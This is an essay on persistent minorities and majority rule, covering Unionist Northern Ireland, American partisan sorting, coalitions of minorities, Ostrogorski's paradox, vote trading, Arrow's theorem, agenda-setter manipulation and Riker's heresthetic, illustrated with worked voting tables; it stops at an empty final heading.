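Banda (2026), in *Cross-pressured voters in Africa*, used survey data from 34 countries to study people who identify with the ruling party but think badly of the economy. This related conflict, between loyalty and judgement, need not involve two social groups. Ruling-party supporters who expected the national economy to get worse were more likely to abstain than to switch to the opposition. Those unhappy with their own household's finances mostly stayed loyal, which Banda attributes to the local benefits that ruling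 parties hand out.

Opposition supporters who were optimistic about the economy, by contrast, tended to move to the ruling party. So the ruling party loses some votes when its supporters are unhappy, but few of those go to the opposition, and it can gain votes when opposition supporters are hopeful. Banda used a single round of surveys rather than following people over time, and inferred that people had switched if they named one party as theirs and another as their choice. Still, his results are a problem for the idea that divided loyalties make coalitions shift. In a country where the opposition is weak or supporters fear losing jobs and favours, divided loyalties may leave the same party in charge with fewer people voting for it.

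### Northern Ireland, 1921 to 1972

The Ulster Unionist Party governed Northern Ireland throughout the half century that the region had its own parliament within the United Kingdom. It won all twelve general elections from 1921 to 1969 and never took fewer than 32 of the 52 seats. The party wanted to keep Northern Ireland in the United Kingdom, and nearly all its voters were Protestants, who made up about two-thirds of the population. Most Catholics wanted a united Ireland. Historians credit the Nationalist members with one successful bill in the whole period, the Wild Birds Protection Act of 1931.

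The border produced this majority. When Britain partitioned Ireland, Unionist leaders settled for six of Ulster's nine counties. In the 1911 census, Protestants were about a quarter of the people in Ireland as a whole, about 56 percent in the nine counties, and about 66 percent in the six.

Class cut across religion considerably in Northern Ireland. Edmund Aunger's *Religion and Occupational Class in Northern Ireland* (1975) used the 1971 census to compare the Protestant and Catholic workforces. About 15 percent of Protestants and 12 percent of Catholics had professional or managerial jobs, while 15 percent of Protestants and 25 percent of Catholics were unskilled or unemployed. Catholics were worse off, but many poor Protestants might have shared an interest with them. In October 1932, unemployed people from both communities marched together in Belfast to demand more relief.

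No lasting alliance followed. The Northern Ireland Labour Party tried to appeal to workers of both religions, but eventually it had to take a side on the border. In 1949, after the Dublin government had announced that Ireland would leave the Commonwealth and become a republic, the Unionist prime minister called an election on the union with Britain, and Labour lost both its seats. It recovered in Belfast and won four seats in 1958, still far too few to threaten the government.

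Miller's table doesn't describe what happened here because it treats each issue as a separate vote, whereas voters in an election choose between packages of positions. A Protestant shipyard worker might agree with Catholic workers about wages and housing, but if he cares most about the border, he votes Unionist and gets the Unionist position on everything else. Cross-cutting opinions protect a minority only if enough people care about more than one of the divisions.

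In 1929 the Unionist government also replaced proportional representation in parliamentary elections with single-member districts. This had little effect on the number of Nationalist seats, but it hurt Labour and the independent Unionists, the parties most likely to divide the Protestant vote. The change made it harder for voters to express the disagreements that might have broken up the majority.

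Ward boundaries favored the Unionists even more in the city of Londonderry. According to the Cameron Commission, which the government appointed to investigate the disturbances of 1968, the city had 14,429 Catholic voters and 8,781 others in 1967. Catholics were 62 percent of the electorate, but Unionists held 12 of the 20 council seats. One ward contained 10,047 of the Catholic voters and elected 8 councillors, while the other two had Protestant majorities and elected 12.

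Catholics did not lose on everything. After 1945, Northern Ireland copied most of Britain's new welfare state, which helped poor families of both religions. John Whyte (1983), in *How Much Discrimination Was There under the Unionist Regime, 1921–68?*, found the strongest evidence of discrimination in electoral practices, public employment and policing, and weaker evidence in housing and regional policy. Protestants who wanted a Labour government never got one. So no group won on every issue, but one group won on who governed and on the constitution for as long as the parliament existed, and those victories gave its party control of most other decisions.

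Unionist rule ended through a civil rights movement, rising violence and finally the British government's suspension of the parliament in March 1972, rather than through shifting coalitions. By then, a Catholic who had turned 21 in 1921 was in their seventies. The Protestant majority of 1921 has since disappeared, but only after a century. In the 2021 census, 45.7 percent of people were Catholic or had grown up in Catholic families, compared with 43.5 percent who were Protestant or from another non-Catholic Christian background.

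### Sorting in the United States

In *Partisans without Constraint*, Delia Baldassarri and Andrew Gelman (2008) used American election surveys from 1972 to 2004 to measure how closely people's positions on issues tracked their party and each other. The correlation between party and issue positions rose by about 0.05 per decade, while the correlation between pairs of issues rose by only about 0.02. Opponents of abortion, for instance, had become more likely to be Republicans, but people's views on abortion were not a much better guide to their views on taxes than before.

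The second result matters more for whether the same people would win on every question, because Miller's r depends on how issues relate to each other. The correlations between most pairs of issues were far below the 0.58 needed for a majority of people to win on both of two issues that each split 60–40. Two later findings make this less reassuring. Austin Kozlowski and James Murphy (2021), in *Issue Alignment and Partisanship in the American Public*, added more recent surveys and found that the links between issues had strengthened considerably since 2004. Stephen Ansolabehere and colleagues (2008), in *The Strength of Issues*, showed that answers to single survey questions contain a lot of random error, which makes people's opinions look less connected than they are.

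Lilliana Mason argues in *Uncivil Agreement* (2018) that the more important change is in people's identities. Party has increasingly lined up with religion, race and ideology, so members of opposing parties are more likely to differ in these other ways too. In an experiment she reported in *A Cross-Cutting Calm* (2016), people read messages that threatened their party. Those whose identities all pointed to the same party became angrier than those whose identities conflicted, as Simmel and Lipset would have expected. On her account, hostility can grow even between people who disagree little about policy.

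The newest figures show the parties more sorted by ideology but less sorted by race. Gallup (2025), in *U.S. Political Parties Historically Polarized Ideologically*, reported that in 2024 a record 77 percent of Republicans called themselves conservative and a record 55 percent of Democrats called themselves liberal, up from 25 percent of Democrats in 1994. Pew Research Center (2025), in *Behind Trump's 2024 Victory, a More Racially and Ethnically Diverse Voter Coalition*, matched survey respondents to official records of who had voted and found that Hispanic voters preferred Kamala Harris by 51 to 48 percent, after preferring Joe Biden by 61 to 36 percent in 2020. Donald Trump's share of Black voters rose from 8 to 15 percent. Education divided the parties sharply, with college graduates favouring Harris by 57 to 41 percent and voters without a degree favouring Trump by 56 to 42.

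Many Americans also identify with neither major party. In *New High of 45% in U.S. Identify as Political Independents* (2026), Gallup reported that 27 percent of adults identified as Democrats and 27 percent as Republicans in 2025. Most independents lean towards one party, however, so this is weaker evidence against sorting than it appears.

Even complete sorting would create a permanent majority only if one side were reliably larger. Neither side is reliably larger in the United States as a whole, where the presidency changed parties in 2016, 2020 and 2024. When a sorted country has two nearly equal sides, the majority wins on many issues at once but keeps losing power to the other side. Many states are less balanced. After the 2024 elections, one party held the governorship and controlled the legislature in 38 of the 50 states. In a lopsided state, a supporter of the smaller party may lose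 every statewide contest for decades, much as Catholics did in Northern Ireland, but can still turn to the courts and Congress or move to another state.

### What persistent minorities are owed

The legal scholar Lani Guinier argued in *The Tyranny of the Majority* (1994) that a majority has a claim to rule only if it is open to change. She thought that when the same group always wins, fairness requires taking turns. One of her examples is a high school in Chicago where students chose the music for their senior prom by majority vote. The white majority's songs won every time. Black students could vote but could not get even one song on the list, and they held a separate prom.

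Guinier favoured *cumulative voting* as one remedy. Suppose a council elects all five of its members at once, and each voter has five votes and may give them all to one candidate. A group with just over one-sixth of the voters can then be sure of one seat if its members give all their votes to the same candidate, because five rivals cannot all get more votes than that candidate. Under five separate majority contests, a united 51 percent could take every seat. Chilton County, Alabama, adopted cumulative voting for its seven-member commission in 1988. Black residents, a little over a tenth of the population, helped elect the county's first Black commissioner in modern times.

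But winning a seat does not guarantee influence. In Etowah County, also in Alabama, the white commissioners responded to the arrival of a Black commissioner by voting to take control of road money away from individual members. The Supreme Court ruled in 1992 that the Voting Rights Act did not require federal approval for the change. Guinier therefore also proposed rules inside legislatures, such as requiring more than a simple majority for some decisions.

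The philosopher Thomas Christiano thinks a minority can have a complaint even when nobody intends to harm it. A majority might sincerely try to treat a minority well and still never agree with it about what good treatment is. In *The Constitution of Equality* (2008), he argues that democracy gets its authority from treating people publicly as equals, in a way they can see. People who lose every time live under laws that reflect only others' judgements, so they have reason to doubt that they count as equals. On this view, persistent defeat weakens the majority's right to the minority's obedience, and institutions should guarantee the minority some share of the outcomes.

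Abizadeh argues that the inequality is one of power. Suppose five people decide by majority vote. If each votes by tossing a coin, any one person's vote decides the result three times in eight, because the other four split evenly that often. If three of them always vote together, the votes of the other two never affect the result, although the rules still give everyone one vote. He concludes that institutions such as federalism, which let a minority govern itself on some matters, can serve democratic equality and need not be exceptions to it.

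Neither Guinier's nor Christiano's principle easily settles which persistent losers have a fair complaint. People who want to restore racial segregation also lose year after year, and few would say they deserve a turn. A persistent minority has a stronger case when it wants to choose the language its schools use than when it wants to deprive others of a right. Both principles therefore need an account of which interests count, and majorities and minorities may disagree about that too.

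The remedies can also preserve the division that made them necessary. Under the 1998 Good Friday Agreement, members of Northern Ireland's assembly register as unionist, nationalist or other. Some decisions need either a majority of all members and of both the unionist and nationalist groups, or 60 percent of all members and at least 40 percent of each group. Neither community can govern alone, but the largest party of either can bring down the government, and the Democratic Unionist Party left Northern Ireland without one between 2022 and 2024. In 2022 the Alliance Party, which appeals to both communities, won 17 of the 90 seats. Its members register as other, so in these votes they count towards the overall total but not towards the support required from either group.

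## How outvoted minorities combine to beat a majority

Outvoted groups can sometimes win under plain majority rule by joining forces, without the new rules that Guinier and Christiano want for persistent minorities. In *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957), the economist Anthony Downs described a *coalition of minorities*, in which people who lose on different issues together form a majority for a package of minority positions.

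Miller illustrates the idea with three voters and two issues. Suppose a town has to decide whether to close its theatre and whether to close its bus route. Voter 1 wants to close both. Voter 2 rides the bus and would close only the theatre. Voter 3 goes to plays and would close only the bus route. Voters 2 and 3 each care most about the service they want to keep.

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
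|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | Close both | Keep only the bus | Keep only the theatre | Keep both |
| Voter 2 | Keep only the bus | Keep both | Close both | Keep only the theatre |
| Voter 3 | Keep only the theatre | Keep both | Close both | Keep only the bus |

If the town votes on each service separately, it closes both, by two votes to one each time. But voters 2 and 3 would rather keep both services than close both. A party that promised to keep both would therefore beat a party that promised to close both, even though it took the unpopular side of each issue.

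The winning package is not safe either, because the four packages form a cycle:

- "Keep both" beats "close both" with the votes of 2 and 3.
- "Close both" beats "keep only the bus" with the votes of 1 and 3.
- "Keep only the bus" beats "keep only the theatre" with the votes of 1 and 2.
- "Keep only the theatre" beats "keep both" with the votes of 1 and 3.

### When the coalition succeeds

People who hold the minority position on both issues will always join the coalition, because its package gives them everything they want. *Mixed* voters, who win on one issue and lose on the other, join only if they care more about the issue they lose. Let F be the share of mixed voters who do. With p₁, p₂ and r defined as before, the coalition wins if

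(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) + r + F × [p₁(1 − p₂) + (1 − p₁)p₂ − 2r] > ½.

With two independent 60 percent majorities, 16 percent of people lose on both issues and 48 percent are mixed, winning on one and losing on the other. A coalition of everyone who loses on both needs more than another 34 percent of the population to win, so F, the share of mixed people who join it, must exceed about 71 percent. If the share who lose on both is higher than under independence by r = 0.10, it rises to 26 percent, only 28 percent are mixed, and F must exceed about 86 percent. Once r reaches 0.14, at least half of the people win on both issues, and the coalition cannot win however strongly the others feel.

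The coalition can win more easily when the majority on each issue is smaller. If the issues are independent, F must exceed about 60 percent when both majorities are 55 percent, and about 98 percent when both are 70 percent.

For the package to win, F, the share of mixed voters who support it, must be more than half. If mixed voters divided evenly, support for the package would equal the average size of the two minorities, which is below 50 percent because each minority is. So a coalition of minorities can win only if most mixed voters care more about the issue on which they are in the minority.

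A common reason a minority might care more about the issue it loses is that a few people get the benefits while everyone else pays only a little. *On Division of the Question* (Kadane 1972) describes legislators who badly want spending in their own districts and mildly oppose it elsewhere. Each project would fail by itself, but a bill that funds projects in more than half of the districts passes.

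A coalition of outvoted minorities fails when voters who win on one issue and lose on another care more about the one they win. Downs called this the rule of a passionate majority. Northern Ireland's Protestant workers seem to be an example, since many put the border ahead of wages and housing.

The political scientist Tse-min Lin found in 1991 that coalitions of minorities can sometimes become more likely when opinions cross-cut less, which seems to contradict these figures. Miller explains that Lin's measure ignored direction, so it grouped negative values of r with positive ones. Negative values help the coalition a little. For example, with two 60 percent majorities and r = −0.16, F has to exceed only 62.5 percent.

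As the number of issues grows, more people lose on at least one, so a coalition of outvoted minorities has more potential members. But someone who wins on eight issues out of ten will rarely give up all eight for the other two, so Miller thinks a coalition against all the majority positions at once becomes unlikely. A coalition needs to overturn only some of them, however, and ten issues contain more than 1,000 combinations of two or more, including 45 pairs. The chance that a coalition can succeed on at least one of these combinations seems to grow with the number of issues.

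### The only possible Condorcet winner

A voter's preferences are *separable* if the side she prefers on each issue doesn't depend on how the other issues turn out. Voter 2, for example, wants to keep the bus whether or not the theatre closes. Kadane and Miller both proved that if everyone's preferences are separable and there are no ties, the only package that can be a Condorcet winner is the one made up of the majority position on every issue.

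Only the package that takes the majority position on every issue can be a Condorcet winner. Any other package contains at least one minority position. Switching that position to the majority's creates a new package that differs from the old one on only that issue, so everyone who holds the majority position on it prefers the new package. The old package therefore loses a majority vote to the new one and is not a Condorcet winner.

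The remaining package, which has all the majority positions, may still lose to a coalition of minorities, as "close both" did. But switching the winning package to the majority position one issue at a time leads back to the package that lost, and each switch wins a majority vote. So a coalition of minorities that beats the package of majority positions always creates a cycle.

This result connects the two schools more closely than Dahl realised. Miller (1977) reports in *Logrolling, Vote Trading, and the Paradox of Voting* that Dahl's *Preface* includes an example in which a platform of majority positions loses to a coalition of minorities. Dahl knew about preference cycles and mentioned them elsewhere in the book, but he didn't recognise that his own example had to contain one. Downs saw at least the practical consequence. If the platform of majority positions can lose, so can every other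 platform, and an opposition party that waits for the government to commit to a platform can always find another that beats it.

Thirty yes-or-no issues allow more than a billion packages of positions, and Baharav and colleagues proved that checking whether any of them beats the package of majority positions is co-NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast in every case. They suggest that this difficulty partly protects the package of majority positions, because its opponents may not find the alternative that beats it. The protection is probably weak in practice, since the result concerns the hardest cases and a politician may only need to notice two outvoted groups.

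### Issues that depend on each other

Preferences are often not separable. A bridge may be useless without a road to it, and money spent on a hospital is not available for a school. Miller himself calls separability "quite restrictive and in many cases quite implausible". He shows what can happen without it using an example from the economist Peter Bernholz, in which the two issues are whether to build a bridge and whether to build the road to it.

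| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | Neither | Both | Bridge only | Road only |
| Voter 2 | Road only | Both | Neither | Bridge only |
| Voter 3 | Bridge only | Both | Neither | Road only |

Voter 1 would rather build nothing, but wants the road if the town builds the bridge. Two of the three first choices leave out the bridge, and two leave out the road. If everyone votes on each project according to their favourite package, the town builds neither.

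Yet voters 2 and 3 both prefer building both projects to building neither. "Both" also beats "bridge only" and "road only", so it is a Condorcet winner, even though separate votes would reject each project. Here voters who lost on different issues combine to reach an outcome that no other majority wants to change, and there is no cycle. We therefore can't use the theorem to infer a cycle from every package deal in a real legislature, because the inference depends on whether the issues in the package affect one another.

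### A party that most voters reject on every issue

Minority positions can also win when every voter cares equally about all the issues. In one example, two parties take opposite sides on three issues, and everyone votes for the party they agree with on at least two.

| Share of voters | Taxes | Schools | Defence | Votes for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17% | Party A | Party A | Party B | Party A |
| 17% | Party A | Party B | Party A | Party A |
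| 17% | Party B | Party A | Party A | Party A |
| 49% | Party B | Party B | Party B | Party B |
| Result | B, 66–34 | B, 66–34 | B, 66–34 | A, 51–49 |

A party can win an election even though 66 percent of voters disagree with it on each of three issues, such as taxes, schools and defence. The 49 percent of voters who disagree with it on all three are in the majority on every issue but still lose the election. Douglas Rae and Hans Daudt named this Ostrogorski's paradox in 1976, after Moisei Ostrogorski, a Russian critic of political parties.

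*Complexities of Majority Voting* (Miller 2015) distinguishes the paradox from a coalition of minorities. The town's voters were such a coalition, supporting an unpopular package because each cared most about a single issue. In the paradox, Party A's voters support the party because they agree with it on two of the three issues. In both cases the package of majority positions loses, so if preferences are separable, there is no Condorcet winner.

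The paradox in this strict form is probably rare. *On the Probability of the Ostrogorski Paradox* calculates that with three issues and a large electorate, its probability stays below 2 percent however closely voters follow the parties' positions. The paradox can't happen with two issues, and its probability is close to zero with four. These figures come from mathematical models rather than election records.

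Baharav and colleagues show that if everyone gives the issues the same weights and at least three-quarters of voters support each majority position, no other package can beat the package of majority positions. This guarantee fails if voters weigh the issues differently from one another. Suppose three issues each divide voters 75 to 25, and no one belongs to more than one of the three minorities. If everyone in a minority cares more about that issue than about the other two combined, the package of minority positions wins by 75 to 25.

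### Vote trading and the people left out

Members of a legislature can build such packages by trading votes. James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock defended the practice in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962) because it lets people express how much they care about each issue. Tullock also claimed that preference cycles would vanish if trading became normal. Miller reviews half a dozen later papers with nearly the opposite result, that majority preference must contain a cycle when preferences are separable and a majority can gain by trading.

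Riker and Brams (1973), in *The Paradox of Vote Trading*, studied vote trades between two members. Each has to be on the winning side of one bill and the losing side of the other, care more about the bill they are losing, and have the deciding vote on the bill they are winning. Each then changes sides on the bill that matters less to them. Riker and Brams showed that the traders gain, but that members outside the trade may end up worse off.

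An example that Miller adapts from the political scientist Thomas Schwartz shows how large a group may bear it. Five members vote on two bills:

| | Bill A | Bill B | Cares more about | Would rather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | For | Against | Bill B | Defeat both |
| Member 2 | Against | For | Bill A | Defeat both |
| Member 3 | For | Against | Bill A | Pass both |
| Member 4 | Against | For | Bill B | Pass both |
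| Member 5 | For | For | | Pass both |

If everyone votes as they prefer, both bills pass by three to two. But members 1 and 2 can agree to vote against both, and then both fail by three to two. This leaves a majority, members 3, 4 and 5, all worse off. They could undo the deal by agreeing to vote for both bills, but they would have to find out about it in time and trust one another.

There is no cycle here, and passing both bills is a Condorcet winner. The example refutes a general version of the claim in Koehler (1975), *Vote Trading and the Voting Paradox*, that vote trading and cycles occur under the same conditions. Miller finds that the claim holds for three members voting on two bills, because any two of the three are already a majority. In a larger body, two well-placed members may be enough for a successful trade, so the trade doesn't establish that a coalition of minorities has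 majority support.

Riker and Brams also found that trading can leave everyone worse off, including the traders. Suppose each pair among three legislators makes a deal that is worth $1 to each partner and costs the third legislator $3. Each legislator gains $2 from two deals and loses $3 from the deal between the others, ending up $1 poorer. Refusing to trade doesn't prevent the loss, because a legislator who refuses gives up the $2 while the other two can still make their deal. Riker and Brams concluded that occasional trading probably benefits society but that systematic trading may not.

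Uslaner and Davis (1975), in a reply also called *The Paradox of Vote Trading*, extended the analysis to bodies that require unanimity and found the paradox there too, so a stricter voting rule does not necessarily prevent it.

### Packages and separate votes

Kadane collected the results of nine attempts to revise American state constitutions between 1967 and 1969, which offer some evidence that the way proposals are packaged affects whether they pass. California, Maryland, New Mexico, New York and Rhode Island each put their revisions to voters as a single package, and all five failed. Florida, Hawaii, New Hampshire and Pennsylvania divided theirs into 37 parts, and voters approved 35 of them.

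Kadane's explanation is that most voters favoured reform but each change had a few strong opponents. These opponents voted together against a single package but were divided when the changes were put as separate questions. The pattern rests on only nine cases, and the states chose how to submit their revisions, so those that used a single package may also have proposed more radical changes. Voters in those five states never voted on the parts separately, so nobody knows how many would have passed.

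Packages matter most to universal losers, who can exist alongside a cycle even though permanent losers cannot. In the earlier example of two independent 60 percent majorities, suppose that three-quarters of the mixed voters care more about the issue they lose. Those voters are 36 percent of the electorate, and together with the 16 percent who are universal losers they give the package of minority positions 52 percent support. Majority preference then cycles, but the universal losers would still lose both issues if the votes were separate.

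Voters who are outvoted on both issues can therefore join a winning coalition through a package deal. They get their way on both issues, while their partners, who are in the minority on only one, get their way on just that one. But the deal requires enough of these partners, and there are few where both issues divide people along the same lines, as religion and the border did in Northern Ireland. Many of the minorities that most need a package deal therefore can't make one.

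Rules of procedure can also prevent package deals. *Robert's Rules of Order*, a widely used manual for meetings, lets any member demand separate votes on a motion that combines unrelated subjects. Kadane proved that if the chair automatically divided every amendment this way, and preferences were separable, the package of majority positions would defeat every amendment. An AI system that enforced the majority position on each issue would likewise prevent package deals.

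Voting on proposals separately can even leave everyone worse off. In another of Kadane's examples, a committee of three considers three proposals, each of which takes a dollar from a different member and gives 30 cents to each of the other two. Each proposal passes by two to one. Every member pays a dollar and receives 60 cents in total, so all of them would prefer that all three proposals fail.

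## Riker's argument that cycles make the majority will incoherent

In *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982), William Riker argued that preference cycles discredit a theory of democracy he called *populism*, which holds that elections reveal what the people want and that policy should follow it. He objected to it as empty, rather than as immoral or dangerous, because voting cannot reveal a will that does not exist. Ingham (2013), in *Social choice theory, populism, and popular control*, quotes his conclusion that people who "speak in meaningless tongues" cannot make the law that is supposed to free them.

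Riker's argument has three premises:

1. Fair voting methods can pick different winners from the same preferences.
2. Majority preference can cycle, and outsiders often cannot tell whether it has.
3. The outcome then depends on who controls the agenda and who votes strategically.

He concluded that election results reveal no popular will, and that all voting can do is remove officials from office.

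### One set of ballots, three winners

Suppose 100 voters rank three candidates:

| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | A | C | B |
| 35 | B | C | A |
| 25 | C | B | A |

If the candidate with the most first choices wins, as in elections to the British House of Commons, A wins with 40. If the top two go to a runoff, as in French presidential elections, C drops out and B beats A by 60 to 40. But C is the Condorcet winner, beating A by 60 to 40 and B by 65 to 35. C also wins the *Borda count*, which here gives two points for a first choice and one for a second. C gets 125 points, B 95 and A 80.

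Riker inferred that the voting method decides the result as much as the voters do, so nobody can call the winner the people's choice. But on these ballots, 60 voters prefer B to A and 60 prefer C to A, so A is the majority's last choice even though it has the most first choices. The methods disagree partly because some ignore most of each voter's ranking.

The Borda count and head-to-head comparison both use full rankings, so a conflict between them is more troubling. Dowding (2006), in *Can Populism Be Defended?*, discusses an example from Gerry Mackie, a political theorist who wrote a long rebuttal of Riker. Five people from a business school and four from a theology school must agree on one drink for a reception. The business people rank beer first and coffee second. The teetotal theologians rank coffee first and beer last of six drinks. Beer beats every other drink by five to four, but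 coffee wins the Borda count by 40 points to beer's 25, because the theologians' last-place rankings give beer no points.

Many people would side with the theologians and conclude that the Borda count is better, but its result depends partly on how many other drinks are on the list. Dowding shows this by adding wine, gin, whisky and vodka. The business people rank these just below beer, and the theologians also rank them below beer. Beer now wins the Borda count by 61 to 56, although the theologians want it no more than before. The count is therefore not the measure of how intensely they dislike beer that it seemed to be. Dowding thinks the theologians need a right to a drink they can accept, since no method based only on rankings can identify a preference as urgent.

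### Arrow's theorem

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that these difficulties are not confined to particular methods. He considered any rule that takes people's rankings of three or more options and compares the options for the group. The rule must work for every possible combination of rankings, and Arrow asked whether it could also meet four conditions:

- **Transitivity:** if the group ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, it ranks A at least as high as C.
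- **Unanimity:** if everyone prefers A to B, so does the group.
- **Independence:** the group's ranking of A and B depends only on how people rank those two.
- **No dictator:** there is nobody whose preferences the group always follows.

No rule meets all four conditions. Majority voting fails transitivity whenever there is a cycle. The Borda count fails independence. Suppose four lawyers, who rank coffee first and beer second, replace the theologians at the original reception. Five people still prefer beer to coffee and four still prefer coffee to beer, but beer now wins the count by 41 to 40.

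A standard proof of the theorem also uses Condorcet's cycle. A set of voters is *decisive* if the group's ranking follows theirs whenever they all agree. By unanimity, the set of all voters is decisive. Suppose a decisive set is split in two, where one part ranks the options A, B, C, the other part ranks them B, C, A, and any voters outside the set rank them C, A, B. Both parts prefer B to C, so the group does too. If the group ranks A at least as high as B, transitivity puts A above C, which only the first part wants. Otherwise the group ranks B above A, which only the second part wants. Either way, one part has prevailed over everyone else on one pair of options, and a further step using independence shows that this part is decisive on every pair. Repeating the split eventually leaves one decisive voter, who is a dictator.

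Under Arrow's theorem, every voting rule breaks at least one of four conditions for some combination of preferences, so Condorcet's paradox is not an isolated anomaly, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* puts it. But majority voting meets all four conditions whenever the preferences people actually hold produce no cycle.

### Cycles that outsiders cannot see

Most elections record only first choices, which cannot show whether there is a cycle. Suppose the 100 voters had ranked the candidates this way instead:

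| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | A | B | C |
| 35 | B | C | A |
| 25 | C | A | B |

The first choices are again 40, 35 and 25, but now A beats B by 65 to 35, B beats C by 75 to 25, and C beats A by 60 to 40. Someone who saw only the first-choice totals could not tell this electorate from the earlier one, where C was the Condorcet winner.

Complete rankings would help, but Riker pointed out that voters may not rank candidates sincerely. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite had each proved in the 1970s that some voter will sometimes do better by misreporting their preferences under any method that always picks a single winner from three or more possible winners, unless the method has a dictator or uses chance.

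Dowding thinks Riker sometimes treats the fact that we cannot always rule out manipulation as if it meant that we never can. He compares this to a man who mishears his wife once and decides that he can never know what she said. Researchers can ask people for their rankings in surveys, where they have less reason to misreport them. But Ingham notes that this works only for a short list of options. If legislators are choosing a tax rate, there are too many possible rates to ask about every pair, so researchers have to assume something about the shape of people's preferences, and that assumption alone may determine whether there is a Condorcet winner.

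### Budgets with two parts

Suppose five legislators want capital gains tax rates of 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30 percent, and each prefers rates closer to their own. Then 20 percent is the Condorcet winner, because three of the five prefer it to any lower rate and three prefer it to any higher one. When options lie along a single line like this, the middle voter's favourite wins.

With two or more dimensions, there is usually no Condorcet winner. Suppose a town of three voters must decide how much to spend on schools and roads. In millions of dollars, voter 1 wants 4 for schools and 4 for roads, voter 2 wants 8 and 4, and voter 3 wants 6 and 8. Each prefers whichever budget is closer to their own ideal, measured in a straight line on a graph. The town starts with 6 for schools and 5 for roads, near the middle of the three ideals. The *agenda setter*, who chooses which options people vote on and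 in what order, then proposes three changes:

| Budget (schools, roads) | Voter 1's distance | Voter 2's distance | Voter 3's distance | In favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start: 6, 5 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 3.0 | |
| First vote: 4, 6 | 2.0 | 4.5 | 2.8 | 1 and 3 |
| Second vote: 8, 8 | 5.7 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 2 and 3 |
| Third vote: 8, 1 | 5.0 | 3.0 | 7.3 | 1 and 2 |

Each change passes by two to one, but all three voters end up further from their ideal budgets than when they started. Two more votes could move the town to nothing for schools and $5 million for roads, and then to $12 million for schools and $10 million for roads. That is a total of $22 million, although no voter wanted to spend more than $14 million.

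This can always happen with these three voters, because their ideals form a triangle on a graph. If a budget does not lie on the side that joins two voters' ideals, moving it towards that side brings it closer to both of them. No budget can lie on all three sides, so there is always a pair of voters who would both gain from a change.

Richard McKelvey proved in 1976 that, when preferences are based on distance, a series of majority votes can lead from any option to any other unless there is a Condorcet winner. Norman Schofield proved a version for other kinds of preferences in 1978. *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (McKelvey 1979) extended the result further, assuming little more than that preferences vary smoothly and that no two people's preferences match exactly in any neighbourhood. Under these assumptions, an agenda can lead almost anywhere, including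 to options that everyone likes less than some alternative. There are exceptions, such as when one voter's ideal is in the centre and the others pair off on exactly opposite sides of it. But Ingham notes that even then, a tiny change in people's preferences can eliminate the Condorcet winner.

The theorems describe preferences and do not predict that real votes will keep moving from one outcome to another. Ingham distinguishes a cycle in what majorities prefer from a series of decisions that returns to where it started. In laboratory experiments, committees have often settled on a decision even when there was no Condorcet winner.

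### How voters can resist an agenda setter

An agenda setter needs a lot of control to produce the budget of 8 and 1. She has to know what each voter wants, make every proposal herself, and stop the voting before anyone can propose the original budget again, because all three would vote for it. The voters must also be *sincere*, choosing the option they like better at each vote without considering later votes.

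Suppose instead that the voters know the whole agenda and one another's preferences. Voter 3 likes the budget of 8 and 8, but can see that accepting it leads to 8 and 1, which is much worse for her. She therefore votes against it, and so does voter 1. The town stays at 4 and 6, close to where it began, and the agenda setter fails.

Nicholas Miller generalised this in 1980. One option *covers* another if it beats that option and everything that option beats. The *uncovered set* contains the options that nothing covers. For example, the starting budget of 6 and 5 covers 8 and 1. Everyone prefers it to 8 and 1, so any majority that prefers 8 and 1 to a third budget must also prefer 6 and 5 to the third. Miller showed that when voters look ahead and the winner of each vote faces the next proposal, they always choose an uncovered option from those on the agenda. Parties have a similar reason to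 avoid covered platforms, because the covering platform does at least as well against any opponent.

Feld and his coauthors (1987) report that nearly every voting process theorists had discussed leads to the uncovered set with certainty or near certainty. Feld, Grofman and Miller also found that agendas move outcomes towards the centre of opinion much more easily than away from it. So the theorem that majority votes can lead to almost any outcome does not mean that all outcomes are equally likely.

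But the protection varies, because people cannot look ahead if the agenda setter hides what comes next or knows their preferences better than they know each other's. The economist Charles Plott and the lawyer Michael Levine described in 1978 how they steered a flying club's choice of aircraft by designing the agenda, and Dowding takes the case to show how much an agenda setter gains from better information. Dividing a fixed sum of money is also a difficult case, because there is no obvious centre and most ways of dividing the money among a majority are uncovered. Even when outcomes are central and nobody manipulates the agenda, a person whose views are far from the centre may lose nearly every vote.

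Rules can also restrict which changes people may propose. If the town votes on schools and roads separately, it settles on 6 for schools and 4 for roads, the middle voter's choice on each. Two voters would prefer 5 for each, but they cannot propose it because it changes both amounts at once. Riker's student Kenneth Shepsle argued in 1979 that legislatures owe much of their stability to such rules. Riker replied in *Implications from the Disequilibrium of Majority Rule for the Study of Institutions* (1980) that people also choose the rules, so those who keep losing under them will try to change them. He thought institutions slow the instability but do not remove it. But his reply assumes that the losers have a way to change the rules.

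### How losers can split a majority

Riker coined the word *heresthetic* for the art of arranging a political choice so that one's own side can win. Unlike persuasion, it can work without changing what anyone thinks about an issue, by changing which issue decides their votes.

Suppose 60 percent of voters favour low tariffs and keep electing a party that promises them. A leader of the other 40 percent then raises the issue of slavery's spread into new territories. If a quarter of the majority (15 percent of all voters) oppose that spread and care more about it than about tariffs, they may switch sides, giving the former minority 55 percent. Riker interpreted American politics before the Civil War in roughly this way, with opponents of the dominant Democratic Party raising slavery until it split northern Democrats from southern ones. Mackie rejects his account of these events.

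The new majority resembles Downs's coalition of minorities, except that a politician has to find the second issue and make people care about it, which is harder than the theorems imply. In *The Heresthetics of Constitution-Making*, on how the convention of 1787 designed the American presidency, Riker himself began with the constraints that institutions, culture and ideology place on possible outcomes. He thought those constraints still left room for creative politicians.

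Heresthetic gives losers a reason to keep looking for issues that divide the winners, which makes it one of the stronger arguments against a permanent majority. But winners can use it too, as Northern Ireland's prime minister did when he made the border the issue of the 1949 election. Losers also need to be free to raise the new issue. A government that controlled the press or what people saw online might never have to face a question that could divide its supporters.

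### What a cycle leaves standing

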